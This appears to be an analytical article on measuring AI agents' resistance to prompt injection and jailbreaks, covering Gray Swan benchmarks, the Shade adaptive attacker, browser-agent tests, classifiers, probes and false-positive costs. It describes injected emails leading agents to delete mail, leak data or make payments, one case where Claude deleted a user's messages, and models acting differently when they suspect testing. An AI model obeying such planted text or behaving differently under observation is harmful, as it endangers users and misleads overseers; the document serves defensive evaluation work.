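The gap probably arises because some targets are much harder than others. An attacker who has failed 50 times is probably facing a hard target, so another 50 attempts will add little to the chance of success. A simple model with invented proportions reproduces the pattern by assuming that attacks never succeed on 37% of tasks and that each attempt on the others has a 7.5% chance of success.

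| Attempts | Measured | Same chance on every task | 37% of tasks never give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The close fit doesn't prove that 37% of the tasks were unbreakable, since a gradual range from easy to hard could produce much the same figures. But in either case, uneven difficulty never raises the success rate over repeated attempts above what it would be if all tasks were equally hard. If each attempt on task i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the success rate within k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ over all tasks. That average is never higher than 1 − (1 − p̄)ᵏ, the rate if every task had the average probability p̄.

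An attacker who studies each failure should have a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first. The benchmark doesn't measure this because its attacks came from a fixed pool. Anthropic expects that determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses would do better than the benchmark results suggest.

The rate that matters depends on the thief's plan. If a thief sends one email to each of 1,000 companies, the single-attempt rate matters. At 4.7%, the thief could expect 47 successes, even if some companies were easier to fool than others. A thief who wants to rob one particular company needs to know the rate for many attempts and whether that company is one of the hard targets. This example illustrates only the arithmetic, because Gray Swan's attacks are not samples of real fraud.

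### Newer models, newer tests

Anthropic has since stopped using that benchmark, because its later models scored so well that the results no longer separated them. The system card for Claude Opus 5 uses a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The attacks try to get an agent to do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making a payment the user didn't intend. Anthropic reports these results, to which the table adds what independent attempts would have given:

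| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | about 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | about 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | about 38% |

The Claude models had no added safeguards in this test, while GPT-5.6 Sol was accessed through OpenAI's public service, which may include some. Success again rose more slowly over repeated attempts than it would if the attempts were independent.

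The 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 63% for Opus 4.5 come from different attacks, scenarios and numbers of attempts, so they don't show that the risk fell by a factor of 30. The comparison between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 is sound because both faced the same attacks.

The new benchmark is also a fixed set, and the card warns that fixed sets can create a false sense of security. Anthropic therefore uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through trial and error. It made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. When Opus 5 reasoned before acting and had no added safeguards, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about 27 scenarios would have had at least one success, so here too the successes were concentrated in the weaker scenarios.

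The attacker in that test had practised on the same 40 scenarios, but against earlier models. It therefore had more experience with the tasks than a real attacker would, but less with Opus 5 than a persistent attacker might. Anthropic considers the setup generous to the attacker because real attackers seldom know how their target has configured its agent, and they are more likely to be noticed if they try repeatedly.

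A success rate of zero needs the same careful interpretation. In an earlier test of agents operating a computer, Shade never succeeded against Opus 4.5 when the model reasoned first, even with 200 attempts. Anthropic responded by planning stronger attacks.

More recent results are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card, but also warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, held up about as well as Anthropic's largest models against adaptive attackers. On a Gray Swan benchmark, however, Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, so a company choosing a model could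 reach different conclusions depending on which test it looked at.

Differences between developers can be much larger. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes a public tracker in which Gray Swan measures the chance that at least one of 15 injections will compromise a model. That chance ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

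Test results may also be misleading if the model suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. For example, an assistant that thinks its mailbox is a simulation may treat a request about bank details more cautiously than it would in a real mailbox.

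### From weapons questions to a lie in an email

The weapons contests provide some evidence about social engineering, because participants could revise a cover story each time it failed and the classifiers still stopped nearly everything. But the story always had to lead to weapons information, which a classifier can recognise, and the bookkeeper's email contains nothing comparable.

Success also means something different. Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon involves many steps, and a would-be attacker needs help with most of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on their most successful participant, who could get a detailed answer 60% of the time. If a process has ten steps and each answer is independent, the chance of getting all ten in detail is

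0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

This is only a rough picture, because partial answers would still be some help and real steps aren't independent. But it shows how a defence can fail on most single questions and still obstruct the whole project. A defence against fraud doesn't have this advantage, because the fraudster needs to succeed only once, for example by getting one account number changed.

A fraudster also gets better feedback than an attacker seeking weapons information. Anthropic thought its automated grader gave participants an unrealistic advantage, since a real attacker couldn't easily tell whether an answer about weapons was correct. A fraudster only has to check whether the money arrived, though that may take days.

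Anthropic can respond to jailbreakers by watching for accounts that repeatedly set off its classifiers. An attacker who plants text in an email needs no account with the company that runs the assistant, and can use a new address for each attempt. But nobody can send a bookkeeper 198,000 emails without attracting attention. The attacker would have to practise elsewhere, perhaps on a private copy of the same assistant, and hope that what worked there also worked on the bookkeeper's assistant.

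For these reasons, one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is almost no evidence of how often a fraudulent email would succeed. Gray Swan's newer benchmark is closer to the bookkeeper's problem because it tests actions, including unintended payments. But each success rate combines all 1,130 attacks, regardless of technique, so a model could score well by resisting crude commands and still act on a politely worded lie.

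### What an adaptive test of manipulation would need

Researchers could build a better test around a simulated company with a mailbox, accounting software and a set of supplier records that outsiders can't alter. An attack would count as successful if money went to the wrong account, much as in He and colleagues' simulated frauds. Software could check this directly, so participants would have no rubric to exploit.

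The main part of the test should allow only plain messages, without hidden text, encoding or stock override phrases. Otherwise, a good result might show only that the defence detects technical attack patterns. A second part could allow all techniques, since real attackers will combine them.

The attackers should include people who know how fraud works and an automated attacker that can make many more attempts. They would earn money for each successful theft and more for an approach that worked on several companies. Like a real sender, they should see the assistant's replies and whether the payment arrives. In the first round, they might know only the company's address. In later rounds, the researchers could tell them which assistant the company uses and then give them the classifier's rules.

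Other participants should play honest suppliers and managers, who earn money when the assistant handles their requests correctly. Without them, an assistant that refused everything would get a perfect score. Honest people also adapt. A supplier whose request has failed twice may write a third email that is angrier and more urgent, and so more like an attack. A fixed collection of harmless mail would not include such emails, which would probably cause the false alarms that annoy a company most.

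The developers would keep the defence fixed during each round, then update it and let the same attackers try again. A single round favours whichever side adapted last. Several rounds would show whether each update makes fraud slower and more expensive, or only changes which wording gets past the defence.

The report should give the share of companies robbed within one, ten and a hundred attempts, and the false positive rate on honest requests. It should also show how successful attacks were spread across companies and attackers, because an average can hide the fact that one company is robbed every time.

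Finally, the test would have to be large. If n independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate p still consistent with that result at the 95% level solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives roughly p = 3/n. After 300 failed attempts, the true rate could still be 1%. And 300 emails from ten people are not 300 independent attempts, because each person tends to return to the same few ideas. Adding people helps with that, but each of them also needs many attempts, or they will have no chance to adapt. Sharma and colleagues' contest, with 183 active participants and no honest suppliers to pay, cost $95,000 in rewards alone.

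## What a classifier adds to a trained model, and what it costs

The attack success rate measures the whole system, so researchers can measure a classifier's contribution only by running the same attacks with and without it. Anthropic has published results for both conditions several times for its browser agent, which reads web pages and email in the user's own accounts. These tests are closer to the bookkeeper's situation than the weapons contests are, although Anthropic was testing its own product each time.

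### A year of browser tests

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes the first round of testing, from August 2025, which had 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" for an agent that acts without supervision.

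Classifiers probably contributed little to that improvement, because the safeguards were mainly permission settings, better standing instructions and a ban on whole categories of websites. Anthropic had only begun to build and test classifiers. Against a separate set of four technical attack types specific to browsers, such as text hidden where only an agent would read it, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

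One attack that worked before the new safeguards was plain social engineering. An email posing as a message from the user's employer gave a security reason for deleting mail and discouraged confirmation, which is one of the few signs of fraud that a text can contain. Claude deleted the user's messages without asking. With the safeguards in place, Claude called the email a likely phishing attempt and did not delete the messages.

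The second round, in November 2025, gives a cleaner comparison. Anthropic tested four models in three configurations against an automated attacker. The attacker combined techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment.

| Model | Alone | With the original safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
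| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

In this test, the improved safeguards reduced successful attacks by 80% to 86%, whichever model they protected. Switching from Sonnet 4.5 to the more resistant Opus 4.5 reduced them by only 42%. Anthropic had improved both the classifiers and how the system responds to a detection, and the figures don't separate the effects of the two changes.

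These rates are also per attempt. If every attempt against the guarded Opus 4.5 had the same independent 1.4% chance, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once in

1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰ ≈ 76%

of environments. The real share was probably lower, because successes tend to cluster in the weaker scenarios, but Anthropic itself says that a rate of 1% is still a meaningful risk.

### The same safeguards on a harder test

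By 2026, none of the attacks in Anthropic's first browser evaluation worked on the newer models Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even without probes or classifiers, so Anthropic retired it. The replacement uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers.

| Model | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | None | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Probes from November 2025 | 16.7% |
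| Claude Opus 5 | None | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer probes and a check on actions | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Newer probes and a check on actions | 0.3% |

In November 2025, the safeguards reduced successful attacks on Opus 4.5 by about 83%, but the best safeguards from that same month reduced the success of the new attacks by about 5%. The November attacker combined known techniques, which the classifiers' developers presumably also knew, while the professional red-teamers seem to have found others.

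The original safeguards had already shown a similar drop, halving the success rate in the August 2025 test but removing only 5% to 22% of successes in the November one. Safeguards have thus twice done well on the test published with them and much worse on the next, which is a reason to be careful with the zero in the table.

Better training and newer safeguards both appear to have helped. The success rate against the model alone was 78% lower for Opus 5 than for Opus 4.5, and the newer safeguards stopped the remaining attacks. The safeguards also protected weaker models. In a version of the test with 129 environments and ten attempts in each, Anthropic found that 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 alone when it reasoned before acting. With both safeguards, one of the 1,290 attempts succeeded. For Claude Mythos 5, the rate fell from 29.7% to zero.

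Anthropic added the check on actions and the newer probes together, so the browser results don't show how much each contributed. The 2026 figures aren't directly comparable with those from November, because the earlier grading model was no longer available and its replacement, backed by manual review, counts fewer failed attacks as successes. The models also reasoned before acting in the new test, which they hadn't done in November.

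The rates are harder to compare between models because Anthropic counted only the attacks that each model encountered. Opus 4.5 encountered fewer because its actions more often kept it away from the planted text, so its users may have been somewhat safer than the 17.6% rate suggests. Later versions of the test use environments where the model always encounters the attack.

The latest version, in the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, has 110 environments. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 6.04% against Fable 5. With both safeguards, the rates were zero for Fable 5.1 and 0.09% for Fable 5 (one success in 1,100 attempts). But Anthropic explains that the attacks were developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then applied to the newer ones. The attackers had no chance to revise the attacks that the new safeguards stopped.

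Even for attacks of exactly this kind, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3% if 1,100 independent attempts all fail. But ten attempts in one environment are not independent. If each of the 110 environments is counted once, up to about 3% of them could be vulnerable.

### Probes by themselves

Tests of coding agents measured the effect of adding probes without the check on actions. For the September card, Gray Swan supplied a stronger version of Shade, its automated attacker, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios.

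| Model | Without probes | With probes | Share of successes remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, without reasoning first | 40.30% | 37.51% | 93% |

The probes reduced the number of successful attempts against Opus 5 by four-fifths, but at least one attempt still succeeded in each of the 40 scenarios. The probes would hinder a thief who tries each company once far more than one who keeps trying. The attacker had again trained on the scenarios used in the test, and Anthropic treats the result as a stress test.

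Probes have usually done less for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Anthropic reports that in July they lowered the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 7.14% to 5.11%. For an earlier model, Opus 4.6, the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, according to VentureBeat. Those percentages would match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, the number used in later versions of the test.

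### What other developers report

There is little evidence from other companies. VentureBeat compared what four developers had disclosed by the spring of 2026 and found no common standard. OpenAI gave one robustness score for GPT-5.5, 0.963 out of 1 against known attacks that arrive through connected services, down from 0.998 for the previous model. Google claimed better resistance in its documents for Gemini 3 without giving a number, although earlier Google DeepMind research measured how much protection a written warning added to the trained Gemini 2.5.

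Meta's LlamaFirewall, which any company can install, pairs a classifier for incoming text with an action checker called AlignmentCheck. Meta reported that together they reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%, according to VentureBeat. The 17.6% starting rate matches Opus 4.5's figure only by coincidence. AgentDojo is a public benchmark, so this result is weak evidence of how the guardrails would perform against attackers who adapt to them.

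For jailbreaks, Sharma and colleagues tested each layer of defence on a random tenth of the prompts from their first red-teaming programme. About 16% of the prompts succeeded against a model with no safety training and about 14% against the ordinary trained model. An input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%.

Training seems to contribute almost nothing here, largely because of the prompts. Participants had often reworded dangerous questions until they looked innocent, which made the trained model less likely to refuse. The rewording also changed the substance of the questions, so even the untrained model rarely gave a harmful answer. The classifiers clearly added a great deal against these prompts. Training would have looked more effective on a sample of blunt requests.

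### When layers multiply

Suppose an attack fools a model 3.8% of the time and a filter misses 10% of attacks. Multiplying the two gives 0.38%, a tenfold improvement. The general rule is

rate past both layers = P(model fooled) × P(filter misses, given that the attack fools the model).

Multiplying the two rates gives the right answer only if the filter still misses just 10% of the attacks that fool the model. If it misses half of those attacks, the combined rate is 1.9%. If it misses all of them, the filter adds nothing, even though it catches 90% of attacks overall.

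A mixture of easy and hard attacks is enough to break the assumption. The following numbers are invented:

| Kind of attack | Share of attacks | Model fooled | Filter misses | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude command | 90% | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Plausible request | 10% | 29% | 55% | about 16% |
| All attacks | 100% | 3.8% | 10% | 1.6% |

Within each kind of attack, the two layers fail independently. Over all attacks, however, they fail together more than four times as often as multiplying their overall failure rates would predict, because both tend to miss the same kinds of attack. An adaptive attacker who stopped sending crude commands would get past both layers 16% of the time.

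Anthropic says that an attack has to defeat its probes and its action check independently, because the probes examine incoming text and the action check examines outgoing actions. Working at different points makes the two safeguards less likely to share mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee that their errors are statistically independent. The company's tables give the rate for both safeguards together, so they can't be used to check this.

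The coding results suggest that the model and the probes share some weaknesses. If the attacks the probes missed were unrelated to the ones the model would resist, about the same share of successful attacks should still succeed on every model once the probes are added. The share ranged from 20% to 93% and was highest for Sonnet 5, the model hardest to fool on its own. Perhaps the few attacks that can fool Sonnet 5 are also the ones that don't look like injections. The probes may also work better on some models than on others.

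The bookkeeper's email is an extreme case of a weakness the assistant and a probe share, since the assistant finds nothing wrong with the text and a probe on the same text would probably find nothing either. The action check doesn't read the email, so it is less likely to fail at the same time, though how much it helps depends on what the bookkeeper asked for. Phoning the supplier adds more protection than another detector reading the same email, because a phone call fails for different reasons.

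### When one classifier weakens another layer

Adding a classifier can make a system easier to manipulate. Some recent Claude models run with classifiers that look for dangerous requests about cyberattacks or biology. When a classifier flags a request, the system can pass it to an earlier model, often Opus 4.8. This reduces the risk of misuse by the user, but Opus 4.8 is more vulnerable to prompt injection.

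The original version of Shade succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 in July, when the test had no such fallback, and in 2.68% in September, when the fallback was on. Its success rate against Sonnet 5, which never fell back to another model, stayed at about 0.3%. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 produced 95% of the valid responses in the test of Fable 5.1, and that attacks succeeded in 9.77% of those responses. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

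The classifier chose which requests went to the older model, so the two groups may have contained different attacks. On Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, the fallback made no real difference: attack success rates were 0.06% for the older model and 0.07% for Fable 5.1. But in the browser test without safeguards, 21 of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came through a fallback model. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. A company that adds a classifier needs to test the whole system again, because the new layer may change which model handles a request.

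### Refusals and computing costs

The computing cost of constitutional classifiers has fallen sharply. The system that Sharma and colleagues considered practical in 2025 added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the guarded model. It also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues later compared four designs, using the oldest as the baseline for computation:

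| System | Computation compared with the oldest | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe as first stage | 3.5% | 0.050% |

If the oldest system in the table increased the compute needed to run the guarded model by roughly 23.7%, as a related 2025 system did, the final system would increase it by less than 1%.

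Most of the drop in refusal rate, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% in 2026, must have come from something other than the new design, such as different thresholds, rules or training data. The oldest design in the table refused only 0.073%, and the exchange classifier and the cascade both refused slightly less than the final system. The 2025 and 2026 rates also measure different things, since the 2025 rate is an increase over the unguarded model's refusals and the 2026 rate is the share of live traffic that the system would have flagged.

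An average false positive rate can hide a large burden on a few users. Sharma and colleagues found that the extra refusals were more noticeable on harmless questions about chemistry. With broader rules covering several kinds of weapons, the same methods had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on ordinary traffic. A classifier for manipulation would probably make most of its mistakes on messages about money, passwords and deadlines, so it would affect bookkeepers more, since they receive far more of these messages than the average user does.

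With agents, false alarms also add up over a task. Anthropic's two-stage action check for Claude Code wrongly blocked 0.4% of real actions. If the errors were independent, a task with 50 actions would have a

1 − 0.996⁵⁰ ≈ 18%

chance of at least one wrongful block. The agent can often find another way to continue, so most of these blocks would cost time instead of ending the task.

Some safeguards have drawbacks that neither number measures. According to an Anthropic help page, the browser agent's action check can see the latest screenshot, and the company can keep a copy. A bookkeeper's screenshot may contain customers' account details. The 2025 pilot also blocked financial websites altogether, which protected users but prevented the agent from doing any work for them on those sites.

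### Why most flags would be wrong

As in the example of the assistant's 100,000 emails, the rarity of manipulation makes most flags false alarms, even with a very accurate classifier. If b is the share of exchanges that are manipulative, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are correct = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b)).

Suppose 100 exchanges in a million are manipulative and the classifier catches 95% of them. The false positive rates in the first two rows come from the weapons classifiers.

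| False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 95 | about 3,800 | about 2% |
| 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | about 16% |
| 0.0095% | 95 | about 95 | 50% |

At the 0.05% false-positive rate, catching all 100 attacks would raise the share of correct flags only from 16% to 17%. Reducing false positives matters much more, and so does how common attacks are in the traffic. The share would be about 66% if attacks were ten times as common and about 2% if they were ten times as rare.

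The 95% detection rate is an assumption, and so is the idea that a manipulation classifier could match a false positive rate achieved on weapons content. Weapons questions are a small part of ordinary traffic, and they differ from the rest of it much more than fraudulent payment requests differ from honest ones.

A more resistant model makes each false alarm harder to justify. The classifier prevents harm only when the attack would have fooled the model, but it raises false alarms however good the model is. Take the same million exchanges and the 0.05% rate, and assume that the two layers fail independently:

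| Model fooled without the classifier | Successful attacks prevented | False flags per attack prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 17.6% | about 17 | about 30 |
| 3.8% | about 3.6 | about 140 |
| 0.28% | about 0.27 | about 1,900 |

The three rates are browser results for Opus 4.5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, though not all from the same test. Whether 140 false flags are too many depends on what a flag does. If each flag makes the assistant ask the bookkeeper a question that takes two minutes, they take less than five hours of her time, which is a small loss compared with $40,000. If each flag blocks an honest supplier's message, the company may switch the classifier off.

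### Updating, measuring and removing a defence

A classifier can protect a model that is already in use. Between August and November 2025, the attack success rate against the guarded Sonnet 4 fell from 10.7% to 2.0% on the same test, after changes only to the safeguards. This is good evidence that developers can update a separate defence quickly. Training can also be quick, as OpenAI showed with its Atlas browser agent, but it changes the whole model.

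An external classifier that reads only text can be reused with a new model, though its developer would still have to test it again, since the new model may write differently or fail on different attacks. Activation probes are harder to reuse. The final system from Cunningham and colleagues reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its probe would need retraining for a model with different activations.

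The effect of a separate classifier is also easier to measure than the effect of training. Anthropic could compare results with its safeguards on and off, which isn't possible with the training of a finished model. Researchers can compare a model before and after a training stage, as Guo and colleagues at OpenAI did, but outsiders rarely have both versions. A classifier also leaves a record of scores and flags that an operator can review to see which message triggered an alarm, though the reason may not be clear from the record.

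A classifier reduces usefulness only in the exchanges it flags, because it leaves the model's other replies unchanged. Training can affect every reply. It made Guo and colleagues' model slightly worse in ordinary use but did not noticeably harm Gemini.

Training has an advantage over an external classifier when the developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Anyone who runs the model can leave out the classifier, and the developer can't prevent it. Someone seeking weapons information has a strong reason to do this. Resistance trained into the weights comes with the model, although someone with enough skill may be able to train it away.

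For prompt injection, the person running the model is usually the one at risk, so they have a reason to keep the filter. The greater danger is that a company never installs one, which can happen with closed models too. VentureBeat says the low success rates of prompt injection attacks on Anthropic's browser product partly reflect safeguards that developers don't get through the model's programming interface. If the bookkeeper's employer built an email assistant through that interface, it would get the model's trained resistance but would have to add its own probes, action check and rule about phoning suppliers.
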